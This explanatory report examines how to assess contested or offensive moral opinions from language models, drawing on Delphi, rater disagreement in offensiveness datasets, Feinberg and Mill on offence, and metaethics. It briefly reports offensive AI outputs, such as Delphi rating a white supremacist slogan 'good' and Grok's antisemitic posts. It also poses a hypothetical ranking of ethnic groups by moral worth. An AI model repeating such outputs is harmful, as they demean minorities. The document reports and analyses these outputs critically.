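# Judging AI opinions that offend people: objectivity, fairness and human oversight

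## What a machine opinion is, and two cases to test

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them about abortion, war, religion and what the rich owe the poor. Some of the replies are contested outputs, which are answers that state or imply a judgement on which informed people disagree. Some contested outputs also give offence, meaning that people feel resentment, disgust or indignation at them. The company behind the model then has to decide whether anything has gone wrong, and it is unclear whose values it should use.

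In this report, a model has a view if it tends to give certain answers and the tendency is stable, whether or not it believes anything. The tendency matters because the same question can get different replies. A model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the software usually draws one of the likelier ones. Suppose a researcher asks a model two hundred times, in twenty wordings, whether the death penalty is ever just, and 180 of the replies are "no". The model then has a view on the death penalty. If the replies change to "yes" when "murderer" replaces "prisoner" in the question, it has no such view, because its answer depends on the choice of word.

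### Where the tendency comes from

The developer first trains the model on an enormous collection of text, from which it learns patterns of moral attitude as well as grammar. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, report that language models share a human bias towards blaming driverless cars, which presumably no engineer intended. Values enter when the text is selected, because somebody decides which languages and forums to include and what is too hateful to keep, even if they choose to filter nothing.

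Next, people called raters score the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers that score well. The result depends on who the raters are, what the developer asks them to look for, and how the developer handles disagreement between them. If seven out of ten raters prefer the answer that calls assisted dying permissible, and the developer goes by majority vote, the adjustment is the same as if all ten had preferred it.

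Developers also write rules for how a model should answer, and they often leave the scoring to a model grader, an AI system that scores another system's answers against written instructions. This is cheap and fast, but the choice about values then depends on the wording of the instructions and on the grader, which has tendencies of its own from the same sort of training. For example, the rule "show respect to all groups" does not specify whether meat-eaters count as a group.

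Last, the operator, the business that builds a product on the model, places standing instructions ahead of every conversation. A Catholic school and a sexual-health charity could run the same model and get quite different replies about contraception. Changing the instructions can have an abrupt effect. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts after a change to its instructions.

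In many other uses of machine learning, developers can check the result against a ground truth, an answer accepted as correct. For a program that looks for tumours in scans, a biopsy can supply that answer. No laboratory test can show whether a verdict on assisted dying is correct, so developers use what the raters preferred, or what the rule-writers wrote, in place of a ground truth.

### Delphi, 2021

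An early system called Delphi made all this unusually visible because it was built solely to give moral verdicts. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, released it on 14 October 2021 as a paper and a public web demo. Social media users began posting its answers almost at once, according to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022). *Delphi* (2021) examines what it would take to teach a machine to behave ethically, starting from the premise that general rules are easy to state and hard to apply. For example, it is good to help a friend, but not to help a friend spread fake news.

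*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Delphi's makers trained it on examples instead of giving it rules. They started with a version of a Google language model that other researchers had already trained to answer common-sense questions. It had 11 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a compilation of 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, which came mainly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. Each item pairs a short description of a situation, *s*, with a judgement, *j*. Training adjusts the model to make *p*(*j* | *s*), the probability it assigns to the recorded judgement given the situation, as high as possible across the whole collection.

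Delphi did well by its own measure, matching the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time on items it had not seen in training, compared with 60.2% to 79.5% for general-purpose models given no examples in the prompt. It also handled added context, judging killing a bear "wrong", killing a bear to save a child "okay", and killing a bear to please a child "wrong". But the test treated the crowdworkers' labels as ground truth, so the 92.8% shows how often Delphi agreed with those particular people and is no evidence that they were right.

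Within days, the public found that Delphi also gave offensive answers. A press report in the AI Incident Database, an archive of failures of AI systems, records that Delphi rated a white supremacist slogan "good" and rated being straight "more morally acceptable" than being gay. Another report there says it answered "It's okay" to a white man walking towards you at night. Jiang and colleagues later listed the same scene with black people among the queries the system got wrong. Dazed's *An ethical AI trained on human morals has turned racist* reported that Delphi approved of genocide "if it makes everybody happy" and called abortion "murder". Other answers were merely odd. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* noted that Delphi called becoming a robot "bad" and becoming a cyborg "acceptable", and Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reported Delphi's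 verdict that mashing potatoes violently to feed one's children is immoral.

The abortion verdict should be judged separately from the rest, because millions of thoughtful people hold that view and millions reject it. Yet Dazed put it in the same sentence as the ranking of straight people above gay people, because the coverage grouped verdicts by whether they offended people.

The most thorough criticism came from Zeerak Talat, Hagen Blix and four co-authors, who circulated a first version in November 2021 as *A Word on Machine Ethics*. The published version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), sets aside the embarrassing examples and argues that any system of this type is unsafe, however accurate it becomes.

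Talat and colleagues object mainly to the makers' claim that Delphi only described what people think. They argue that a system that answers "it's wrong" is prescribing, whatever its makers intended. They are right about the form of the output. "Most of our crowdworkers would call this wrong" is a description, but Delphi gave only the verdict. A longer label would have partly met the objection, though people might still have used the verdicts as advice.

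They also object to averaging moral opinions. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the mean can land very near the true weight because the errors scatter around it. In their view, morality has no single verifiable answer of that kind, so an average of moral opinions is just the prevailing opinion. A moral realist, who thinks some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or feels about them, can accept that conclusion too, since realism gives no reason to expect the majority to be right. They give the example of prejudice against Roma, which most people share in some parts of Europe. A model trained on judgements collected there could inherit the prejudice and still score very well.

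The remaining complaint is that people change their moral views by arguing, but a person who received a Delphi verdict had nobody to argue with. The crowdworkers did not know what verdicts the system would produce from their answers, and no individual or company took responsibility for any particular verdict.

The makers conceded some of this. Early on, according to Dazed, they acknowledged that Delphi probably reflected the "majority" groups in the United States. Yejin Choi, who managed the research, told GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong* that it was "an irrational response" to think they were building a replacement for human judgement. The feature that compared two statements disappeared from the demo. By 2025, Jiang and colleagues were arguing that using examples leaves less room for the researchers' own values, while conceding that crowd judgements carry shared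 prejudices and need to be corrected by top-down principles. They wrote that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to guide anyone's daily decisions.

They also measured the prejudice by testing Delphi on 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", which combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people. They counted every disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements, most often those about poor or homeless people. When "have" was changed to "should have", the rate fell to 0.2%, which suggests that Delphi had sometimes been describing how the world is. The team then had crowdworkers correct Delphi's answers to 78,131 queries from the demo and retrained the system on them. The rates fell to 0.7% for "have" and 0.1% for "should have".

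Delphi is long obsolete, but researchers still score models in much the same way. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and report that the field still mainly checks whether models match human judgements on carefully chosen scenarios.

### Two cases

Two invented cases show the difficulty more clearly than Delphi's mixed verdicts can. In case A, a model tells users that buying factory-farmed meat is a serious wrong and that most of them take part in it. In case B, a model tells users that members of one ethnic group deserve less moral concern than other people. In both cases, the answer is a view in the sense above, so it stays the same when the question is reworded. No user asked for a provocation, and each model can give fluent reasons on request.

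Both answers offend, but nearly every reader will think B is much worse, and a method of assessment that could not tell them apart would be useless. The strength of the offence is a poor guide, since a livestock farmer may be angrier about A than a bystander is about B. The number of people offended is a worse one, because A accuses most of its readers, whereas B insults a minority, and where most people already share the prejudice, the majority may not mind it at all. Withdrawing whatever offends the most users could therefore mean removing A and keeping B.

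An accusation against the majority is not necessarily a malfunction either. Talat and colleagues cite the nineteenth-century defence of slavery as a once-respectable position that is now widely unacceptable. An opponent of slavery who addressed slaveholders made the same kind of accusation as case A, that they took part, daily and legally, in a grave wrong. Case A may still be wrong, as many accusations against the majority have been, but someone has to examine it before dismissing it.

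### Offensive, mistaken, or out of place

Arguments about AI opinions that may offend people tend to mix up three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether the opinion offends its audience, which a survey can settle. The second is whether it is mistaken, which takes evidence about the claim itself, not about how people feel about it. The third is whether the system should express it, which depends on who asked, what the product is for and what is likely to follow.

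In practice, these questions can have different answers. Delphi's verdict on mashed potatoes was mistaken and offended nobody. A model that correctly tells a grieving son that his father's business failed through fraud may offend him badly. Even if the claim in case A is true, a recipe app that attached it to every request for roast chicken would be a bad recipe app, and its operator could reasonably switch the remark off without taking any position on animals. By contrast, a history tutor may have good reason to set out the racial doctrine in case B, without asserting it, so that students can see how its defenders argued.

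People who say that a model "shouldn't have said that" may mean any of these things. If they mean that the answer was out of place, the remedy is to change the product. If they mean that it was false, they have to explain what makes it false, which is difficult.

### The dilemma

Jiang and colleagues needed a standard in order to call any of Delphi's verdicts biased. They chose the Universal Declaration, and they state openly that they assumed everyone should have all the rights in it. Talat and colleagues, for their part, say that they believe discrimination against Roma to be unethical, which is a moral position and not a finding about datasets. Neither team did anything improper. It is hard to see how either could have avoided it, and the reason can be set out as an argument:

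1. To assess an answer is to compare it with some standard.
2. A standard that can show a value judgement to be right or wrong must itself contain a value judgement. (A poll shows what people think; to treat the poll as decisive is to add the judgement that the majority should prevail.)
3. Informed people dispute every standard that contains a value judgement.
4. To apply a disputed standard is to side with the people who accept it against the people who do not.
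5. Therefore any assessment of a contested output takes a side.

A company that refuses to assess the answers and lets both stand has treated case A and case B alike, and the people whom B demeans will not see that as neutral. So a company appears unable to avoid taking a side, and if it doesn't do so openly, it does so by default.

Resisting the conclusion requires rejecting a premise, and the third looks the easiest to reject because of the word "every". Few people of any politics would defend a moral verdict that changes without reason when "cyborg" replaces "robot". Political opponents may therefore share consistency as a standard, but it rules out little, since a model could rank ethnic groups with perfect consistency.

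## What it shows that people are offended

Offence can serve as a standard for withdrawing an AI's answer only if it is evidence of something that would justify the withdrawal, such as harm to somebody or a mistake in the answer. It looks like a standard that political opponents could share, because people who disagree about abortion can still use a survey to find out how many users an answer upset. A company that withdrew the most upsetting answers could then claim that it had taken no side.

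### Offence, harm and insult

Offence is a feeling, and an answer can cause it without being false or doing damage. Harm is a setback to someone's interests, such as their health, income or reputation. Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, quotes the philosopher Douglas Husak's point that people can suffer harm, unlike offence, without being aware of it. Suppose a landlord asks a model with the view in case B, that one ethnic group deserves less moral concern, to rank applicants for a flat. The family ranked last loses a home but takes no offence, because they never see the list. A livestock farmer who reads in case A that factory-farmed meat is a serious wrong may be angry for a week without losing any customers.

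An insult gives people a reason to object that mere dislike does not. In *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, the legal scholars Simester and von Hirsch (2002) imagine a man who objects to a stranger's bright orange tie. His irritation is real, but it doesn't make wearing the tie wrong, so the stranger owes him nothing. In their view, people do have a claim, grounded in human dignity, against being deliberately demeaned, though feeling insulted doesn't by itself mean that this claim has been violated. Case B is demeaning in this sense because it ranks people below others for what they are. Case A accuses people of something they do, and although the accusation may be unjust, they can answer it or stop doing it.

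Simester and von Hirsch have deliberate insults in mind, but a language model has no evident intention to demean anyone. Ahmet Bilal Aytekin addresses this difficulty in *Should We Be Offended by AI Slurs?*, a September 2025 blog post from the University of Belgrade Faculty of Law. He concludes that people should not be offended by the model itself, but may rightly be offended by what its output reveals about the training data and the design. That seems right for case B, where somebody could have caught the tendency and didn't. He also argues that a slur from a machine harms people as a human's would. His evidence for this is weaker, because much of it comes from harassment campaigns that included threats and lies about the victim, which are very different from a chatbot's answer read in private.

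### When offence counts

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill considered a rule that would permit every opinion as long as its supporters expressed it temperately. He objected that if the test is offence to the people under attack, offence is "given whenever the attack is telling and powerful". By this reasoning, a company that removed offensive answers would lose the best arguments against its users' opinions along with the abuse. Mill also noticed that people demand temperate language mainly from critics of the prevailing opinion, while they accept abuse from the majority's side as honest zeal. He was writing about legal penalties and social stigma, which are far more severe than a company's edits to its own product, but a rule against offence would restrict the same opinions most in both settings.

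*Offense to Others* (1985), the second volume of the American philosopher Joel Feinberg's *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, is the most detailed attempt to say when offence does count. It is about conduct that offends people without harming them. Feinberg asked readers to imagine riding a bus where other passengers eat vomit, have sex and mutilate a corpse. He expected most readers to conclude that the law may forbid some of this even if it harms nobody on board. According to Simpson, Feinberg explained this by comparing offence to a nuisance such as a foul smell, which takes over the attention of people who can't reasonably leave.

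Feinberg wanted legislators to weigh the seriousness of the offence against the reasonableness of the conduct. According to Brubaker, a political scientist who reviewed the book in 1986, seriousness depends on the magnitude of the offence, how easily people could have avoided it, and whether they exposed themselves to it voluntarily. Reasonableness depends on how much the conduct matters to the person doing it, its value to society, where it takes place, whether it could be done in less offensive ways, and whether the motive is spiteful or malicious. Simester and von Hirsch add that Feinberg gave free expression a social value of its own and accepted a ban only when the balance strongly favoured it.

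When a user chooses to question an AI model, the tests about the speaker's own stake and motives are mostly irrelevant. A model has no way of life to which the answer is central, as far as anyone knows, and it bears no malice, though an operator who instructs it to taunt people may. The social value of the answer still counts, because it depends on the people who might want to hear it. Mill thought that silencing an opinion robs those who reject it even more than those who hold it.

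Avoidability and voluntary exposure still apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* explains that Feinberg thought offensiveness could never justify banning a book, because an offended reader can close it. A user can close a chat window just as easily, but a clerk whose employer makes her use the model all day can't simply stop using it. Someone who asks whether eating meat is wrong has invited the answer in case A, but someone who asks for a roast chicken recipe hasn't. The test of less offensive alternatives is stricter for a model than for a person, because a model can very easily restate an argument in milder words. The opinion in case A could become a sober statement about animal suffering, with reasons. Milder words wouldn't help case B much, because the claim itself is demeaning.

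Feinberg's tests help decide whether an answer is out of place, but he deliberately gave no weight to whether people had good reasons for taking offence. Simester and von Hirsch think this was a mistake, because on his approach a public sufficiently irritated by beggars could have grounds to outlaw begging. Simpson worries that regulating offence may teach people to take more offence. He offers this as a conjecture about law, but it is plausible for companies too. If a company withdraws an answer whenever complaints pass a threshold, organised groups have a motive to complain.

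Much of the offence at AI opinions is what Feinberg called profound offence, which people can feel on merely hearing that something exists. People could be angry about Delphi, for example, without having used it. Brubaker explains that in ordinary offence people call a thing wrong because it offends them, whereas in profound offence it offends them because they think it wrong. Profound offence therefore follows from a belief the person already held, and treating the two as separate pieces of evidence counts the same thing twice.

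### The calculation

It may still be true that offensive answers are mistaken more often than other answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of mistaken verdicts offend people and 30% of sound ones do. Take 100 verdicts, half of them mistaken. Thirty of the mistaken verdicts offend people, and so do 15 of the sound ones, so 30 of the 45 offensive verdicts, or 67%, are mistaken. The general rule is:

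odds of a mistake, given offence = odds beforehand × *P*(offence | mistaken) / *P*(offence | sound)

The fraction at the end, called the likelihood ratio, is 0.6/0.3 = 2 here, so offence doubles the odds of a mistake. If a verdict has a 90% chance of being mistaken, the odds rise from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1, or about 95%. If the chance is 10%, it rises to 18%, so the verdict is still probably sound. A lack of offence is also evidence, and with the same figures it would lower the chance of a mistake from 50% to 36%.

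Nobody knows how often mistaken moral verdicts offend people. To find out, a researcher would need a list of mistaken verdicts, and people who disagree about the verdicts wouldn't agree on the list.

The same figures could also arise if offence adds nothing to what a poll of common belief would show. Suppose people take offence only at answers that depart from common belief, and that 75% of these departures offend them, whether sound or mistaken. If 80% of mistaken verdicts and 40% of sound ones depart from common belief, then 60% of mistaken verdicts and 30% of sound ones offend people, as before. But once a poll has shown that an answer departs from common belief, the likelihood ratio for offence is 0.75/0.75 = 1, so the offence is no further evidence of a mistake. The poll result is itself evidence of a mistake only if common belief is a decent guide to the question. If sound and mistaken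 verdicts depart from common belief equally often, neither the poll result nor the offence is evidence either way.

The number of offended people is misleading for a related reason. Ten independent reactions, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would together multiply the odds by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. But if the ten people grew up with the same beliefs and read the same headline, their reactions together provide closer to one person's worth of evidence than ten.

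In case A, people tend to resent the accusation whether or not it is true, so the likelihood ratio is probably close to 1 and readers should keep the probability they started with. In case B, most readers would be nearly certain of a mistake before hearing that anyone was offended, so the offence adds little evidence. On the invented figures, it would raise the probability of a mistake from 99% to 99.5%.

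### Revulsion and reform

Some people would put the likelihood ratio far above 2 for the strongest reactions. Leon Kass, an American physician and bioethicist, argued in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), an essay against human cloning, that deep revulsion can express a wisdom that people cannot fully put into words. His examples included incest between a father and daughter, even with consent, and eating human flesh. Most people are surer that these things are wrong than of any theory that explains why. Kass granted that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them.

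He is right that people can know more than they can explain. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can name a symptom. But she then sees whether the patient recovers, and over the years these outcomes correct her hunches. It is hard to see what would similarly correct a person's revulsion at cloning.

Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher, argued in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) that disgust is an especially bad guide for the law. She says it expresses a fear of contamination and of reminders that people are animals and will die, and that societies have repeatedly projected it onto groups such as Jews, women and gay men. She trusts indignation more because it involves the thought that someone has done wrong or caused damage, which other people can examine. In case B, people who hold such a view often feel disgust at the group, while people who reject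 the view feel revulsion at the view itself, so strong revulsion alone can't show which side is right.

Indignation is more open to argument than disgust, but it can be just as mistaken. Mill pointed out that the high priest who tore his garments at Jesus's words was probably as sincere in his horror as respectable people are in theirs.

Mill's examples show that an offensive opinion can be true. Socrates offended Athens, the early Christians offended Rome and the abolitionists offended slaveholders. People also use these examples to argue that public outrage counts in an answer's favour, because the answer may be ahead of its time. A defender of case A might well argue this, but a defender of case B could cite Socrates too. The examples also come from a biased sample, because later generations remember these people partly for having been right. Suppose that in some century 1,000 people offend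 their contemporaries with new moral doctrines, that 20 of them are right, and that later generations remember those 20 and five of the others. Then 80% of the remembered offenders were right, compared with 2% of all the offenders.

Mill did not claim that offensive opinions are usually true. He called it a "pleasant falsehood" that truth always triumphs over persecution, and said that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther and was put down each time. Some true doctrines have probably been lost along with a great many false ones, so we can't tell from the survivors what proportion of offensive opinions were true.

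### Who takes offence

Developers usually measure offence by asking raters whether a text is offensive, but the question is ambiguous. Feinberg (1980), in *The Idea of the Obscene*, observed that someone who calls a thing disgusting normally predicts that it would disgust most people, implies that it disgusts the speaker, and endorses disgust as the right response. A speaker can also mean only some of these. In his example, a nutrition expert might admit that eating insects is disgusting but deny that the disgust is appropriate, because grilled grasshoppers contain so much protein. A rater who marks case A as offensive may likewise mean that it will offend farmers, that it offends her, or that everyone should be offended by it.

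The answers also depend on who the raters are. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues had 641 people rate the same 15 posts. Raters who scored higher on a questionnaire about racist beliefs were less likely to find anti-Black posts offensive, but more likely to object to posts in African American English. A year later, researchers at Google released DICES, a dataset built to show such differences in judgements of chatbot safety. In one part, 123 raters of varied age, gender and ethnicity all judged the same 350 conversations.

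Disagreement is common in ordinary datasets as well. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a collection of social media posts that raters labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The raters disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 posts in the training set. In the test set, they disagreed on 67.9% of the posts labelled offensive, 50.5% of those labelled hate speech and 35.5% of those labelled normal. For 405 of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or merely offensive, which is consistent with people having different thresholds for how severe hate speech must be. But the scale itself may partly explain why disagreement was highest for posts labelled offensive. That label sits between the other two, so a slightly stricter or more lenient rater could choose a different one.

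Often nobody can check which groups of raters disagree. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, report nothing about the raters' demographics. Only three mention the raters' political leanings.

### What a single label hides

Most datasets in that survey reduce each item's ratings to one label. Forty-eight use a simple majority, 27 bring in more raters, and nine discard the items raters disagreed on, which matter most for contested outputs.

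A single label makes sense if there is one right answer and the other answers are mistakes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) shows how repeated ratings could help test this. If two raters disagree about "You're being ridiculous" and each gives the same answer again later, they have different thresholds for offence. If both change their minds about "Oh, that's just perfect", the remark is probably ambiguous. A rater may also misapply her own standard, for instance if she considers sarcasm offensive but regularly fails to notice it. The paper recommends assuming one underlying truth when disagreement comes mainly from difficult items, but not when it comes from differences between raters. Even then, not every threshold is equally good, because a prejudiced rater can also be consistent.

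Averages lose information too. One dataset in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) scores offensiveness as 0 for "no", 1 for "maybe" and 2 for "yes". The average is 1 whether ten raters all choose "maybe" or five choose "no" and five choose "yes". The variance, which measures how far the ratings spread around the average, is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

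A distribution of labels keeps the difference by recording the share of raters who chose each label. Developers can then train a model to predict the shares and score how close its predictions are. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) mentions the Manhattan distance as one such score, which adds up the gaps between the predicted and observed shares. Suppose 70% of raters call an answer offensive and 30% do not. A prediction of 50% for each has a distance of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. A prediction that all raters will call it offensive has a distance of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, though a test against the majority label would count it as correct.

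This takes more raters than most datasets have. The offensiveness dataset above has about four ratings per item, and a hate-speech dataset in the same paper has about 11. When opinion is evenly divided, the observed share has a standard error of 25 percentage points with four randomly chosen raters, 15 points with 11 raters, and about 4.5 points with 123 raters, as in DICES.

The overall shares can also hide who objected. If 20% of raters are offended by case A and 20% by case B, those offended by A may be spread across the population, while those offended by B may include nearly every rater from the group it demeans. A developer can see this difference only by keeping the ratings for each group as well as the total.

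Even when researchers use a distribution of judgments, the way they build it can count dissent as error. Kozminski University's *Does AI have a "better conscience" than we do?* describes a 2025 study in which Alina Landowska and Maciej Skórski used more than 250,000 human annotations to estimate how likely it was that each of over 100,000 texts contained a moral theme, such as harm or betrayal. Their statistical model also estimated how reliable each rater was. Language models ranked on average in the top quarter of raters when measured against these estimates, and missed moral themes two to four times less often than people did. But if reliability is estimated from agreement with other raters, someone who notices a wrong that the others overlook will get a low reliability score.

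A single label is still appropriate for some purposes. *Web(er) of Hate* distinguishes instructions that prescribe one interpretation from instructions meant to capture the variety of people's judgements. A company that has already decided its model must not rank ethnic groups by moral worth can give raters that rule and expect one correct label, because they only have to say whether an answer breaks the rule. If the company wants to know how people react, it should keep all the reactions. It would be a mistake to enforce the majority reaction as if somebody had given reasons for it.

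## What an objective assessment of a value judgement could be

A company that can't rely on its users' reactions may try to assess an answer objectively instead. "Objective" has several meanings, though, and it is easy to establish one of them and then claim another. The philosopher Heather Douglas (2004), in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, distinguishes eight, all of which carry the message "I endorse this and you should too". Four meanings matter for contested outputs:

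- Mind-independent truth: the answer is true whatever anyone thinks or feels about it.
- Informed agreement: suitably informed and reflective people would agree on the answer.
- Impartiality: the assessor's personal preferences did not decide the result.
- Repeatability: other assessors who follow the same procedure get the same result.

Truth and agreement are properties of the answer, whereas impartiality and repeatability are properties of the assessment.

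Douglas leaves mind-independent truth off her list because nobody can check whether knowledge is independent of all human knowers. She briefly wonders whether people might one day compare their knowledge with that of non-human knowers. Today's language models are poor candidates because they learned from human writing.

Agreement is easier to observe, but it can come from a shared blind spot. Douglas therefore distinguishes between people who agree when polled separately and people who still agree after criticising each other's reasons. Criticism works best in a varied group, but it also requires some shared standards and competence, and strict entry requirements make the group less varied. Requiring people to be "suitably informed and reflective" therefore involves an unstated decision about who takes part. A panel on case A, the claim that buying factory-farmed meat is a serious wrong,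 might reach different conclusions depending on whether it excludes everyone who earns a living from livestock or everyone who has never visited a farm.

Impartiality is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* (2014) describes a broad ideal in which value commitments, community bias and personal interests do not influence the result. Douglas thinks banning all values is a mistake, because assessors have to decide, for example, which errors would be worse. She asks instead that they never substitute their values for evidence. She also describes taking a balanced position between the values in dispute, which suits a conflict between factory jobs and clean air, but she rejects balance where racist values are at one end of the range. So balance can't separate case A from case B, the claim that one ethnic group deserves less moral concern, until somebody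 has judged which views should be included. Tests of political bias depend on the same judgement.

Repeatability is the easiest of the four to achieve, and it is compatible with almost any values. Suppose a company marks answers about food out of ten and deducts two points for "moralising", which it defines as any use of "wrong", "cruel" or "should". All graders will give the same answer the same mark. "Factory farming is wrong" gets eight and "Eating meat is a purely personal choice" gets ten, although the second statement is also a moral claim, because it implies that nobody has good moral grounds to object. A rival company could deduct two points for "complacency", defined as any use of "personal choice", and its results would be just as repeatable but favour the other side.

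Douglas makes the same point about multiple-choice tests, which leave no room for individual judgement once somebody has written the answer key. Value judgements go into writing the key, choosing what the procedure counts and setting its thresholds. Anyone could repeat the bias test that Jiang and colleagues ran on Delphi, but the result would still depend on their choice of the Universal Declaration as the key.

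### Whether there is anything to be right about

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true. Five positions cover most of the debate, and what an assessor can say about case A differs between them.

Moral realists think that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of these claims are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) describes this as roughly all that realists share, while its entry *Moral Anti-Realism* adds the traditional requirement, also assumed here, that the facts are objective. A realist can call the claim in case A true or false even if every user disagrees, but realism alone doesn't determine which it is.

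Constructivists think moral facts exist but that people in some sense make them, for instance through the principles they would agree to under fair conditions. *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates this general kind of fact with the value of a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon whatever anyone believes, but it is worth $1,000 only because of what people think it is worth. A constructivist can call the claim in case A true if people choosing principles under the right conditions would forbid factory farming. She then has to specify those conditions, and the verdict may depend heavily on whether anyone choosing the principles speaks for the animals.

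For relativists, a moral claim is true only relative to some person or group. An assessor could say that the claim in case A is true by the standards of a Jain community and false by those of a ranching town, but not that it is simply true. This doesn't make morality a matter of opinion. As the same entry points out, someone could believe that different castes have different duties and that this is an objective fact about the universe.

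Expressivists think that a moral judgement expresses an attitude. A. J. Ayer, an English philosopher, compared "Stealing money is wrong" to saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. In his view, an assessor can share or reject the disapproval in case A, but can't call the judgement true. Later expressivists have tried to find a modest sense in which a moral judgement can be true.

Error theorists think that moral claims are meant to state facts but never do, which is what atheists think about claims that God loves us. According to *Error theory*, they also deny that there are non-objective moral facts, so they wouldn't accept a constructivist defence of the claim in case A. They would call that claim untrue, along with the claim in case B and the claim that farmers have a moral right to carry on as they are, so the theory doesn't favour the farmers.

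### The argument from no moral facts

Some people conclude from all this that companies should stop trying to assess moral answers. Their argument runs as follows:

1. There are no moral facts.
2. If there are no moral facts, no moral judgement is true.
3. To assess an answer objectively is to find out whether it is true.
4. A contested output on a moral question is a moral judgement and nothing more.
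5. Therefore no objective assessment can show that one such output is better than another.

Philosophers have long debated premise 1. According to *Moral Realism*, supporters of the premise point to the depth of moral disagreement, and some add that evolution gave people moral beliefs because those beliefs helped them cooperate, whether or not they were true. Realists reply that many moral disputes come from disagreements about non-moral facts or from the distorting effects of self-interest. They also point out that evolution shaped the abilities people use in abstract mathematics, yet those abilities can produce justified beliefs. Another argument for premise 1 is that people's upbringing and culture would explain their moral beliefs equally well if there were no moral facts. Some realists answer that moral facts do explain things. For example, Hitler's depravity helps to explain what he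 did. These arguments haven't settled the debate, and a company can't wait until it is settled.

Premise 2 is nearly true by definition, although an expressivist who uses "true" in a modest sense would dispute it. Premise 3 uses only one of the four meanings of "objective". Even if no moral judgement is true, an assessment can be impartial and repeatable, and informed people may agree on the result. Premise 4 is false of most real answers, because they also contain factual claims and reasoning, which an assessor can check.

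The argument also does not justify leaving every answer unchanged. "A company should not impose its values on users" is a moral judgement, so if premise 1 is true, no fact makes it correct.

### What an assessor can still check

Even if premise 1 is true, an assessor can still check whether an answer's factual claims are correct, whether the model's verdicts are consistent across similar cases, whether the reasons in the answer are relevant to its verdict, and whether the answer omits anything important. Even an error theorist, who believes that no value judgements are true, could make these checks.

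To make these checks, the assessor has to separate the factual parts of an answer from the evaluative ones. Case A might rest on this argument:

1. Animals on factory farms suffer severely.
2. Buying the meat leads farms to raise more animals in this way.
3. Most users buy it although they could easily eat well without it.
4. It is a serious wrong to cause severe suffering for a benefit that one could easily do without.

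Claims 1 to 3 are mainly factual. Animal scientists can study the suffering, which may be severe for caged hens and much milder for some cattle. Surveys can show how many users buy the meat, and nutritionists can say who would find it hard to give up.

Claim 2 can hold on average even if most purchases of a single chicken make no difference. Suppose a shop orders chickens in crates of 25. Twenty-four out of 25 purchases change nothing, and the remaining one triggers an order for 25 more chickens, so the average purchase adds one chicken. In real supply chains, lower demand also lowers the price and other people then buy more, but economists can estimate the effect. No measurement could establish claim 4, however, and a person who accepts the other three claims but rejects this one has made no factual mistake.

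Case B usually has a factual part as well. Its defenders tend to say that members of the ethnic group have less of some trait on average, such as intelligence or honesty, and that people with less of the trait deserve less moral concern. The factual claim is often false or rests on bad data. Even if it were true, an average wouldn't show how much of the trait any particular member has. The evaluative claim also applies to everybody. If less intelligent people deserve less concern, so do millions of people in the speaker's own group, including those with dementia. Hardly any defenders accept this, so the check for consistency badly weakens case B.

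Case A can fail the same check. A model that condemns pork but approves of eggs from caged hens needs to explain the difference, and so does a user who condemns dogfighting but buys pork. One of them may have a good explanation, but deciding whether two cases are alike in the ways that matter is partly a value judgement.

A defender of case B could also stop appealing to the trait and say that ancestry alone makes people matter less. This position contains no factual error or inconsistency. To reject it, the assessor needs the moral premise that ancestry alone doesn't affect how much a person matters. That premise isn't neutral, but people of almost every political outlook accept it, and far fewer accept claim 4 in case A. So the assessment still depends on value judgements, but the checks show which ones, and some are much less controversial than others.

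Omissions are the hardest to check, because the assessor has to think of what is missing. The answer in case A may ignore farm workers' livelihoods or families who rely on cheap meat, and the one in case B ignores the interests of the people it demeans. A model could help to find such gaps. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) describes Kaleido, a model trained on 218,000 examples of values, rights and duties in 31,000 situations from the Delphi demo. Given a situation such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, Kaleido generates 100 considerations, discards the irrelevant and repetitive ones, and scores the rest for relevance and for whether they support or oppose the action. But OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the training examples, so the relevance score mainly predicts what GPT-4 would have mentioned, and Kaleido is likely to miss considerations that GPT-4 tends to overlook.

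### Three ways of handling the disagreement that remains

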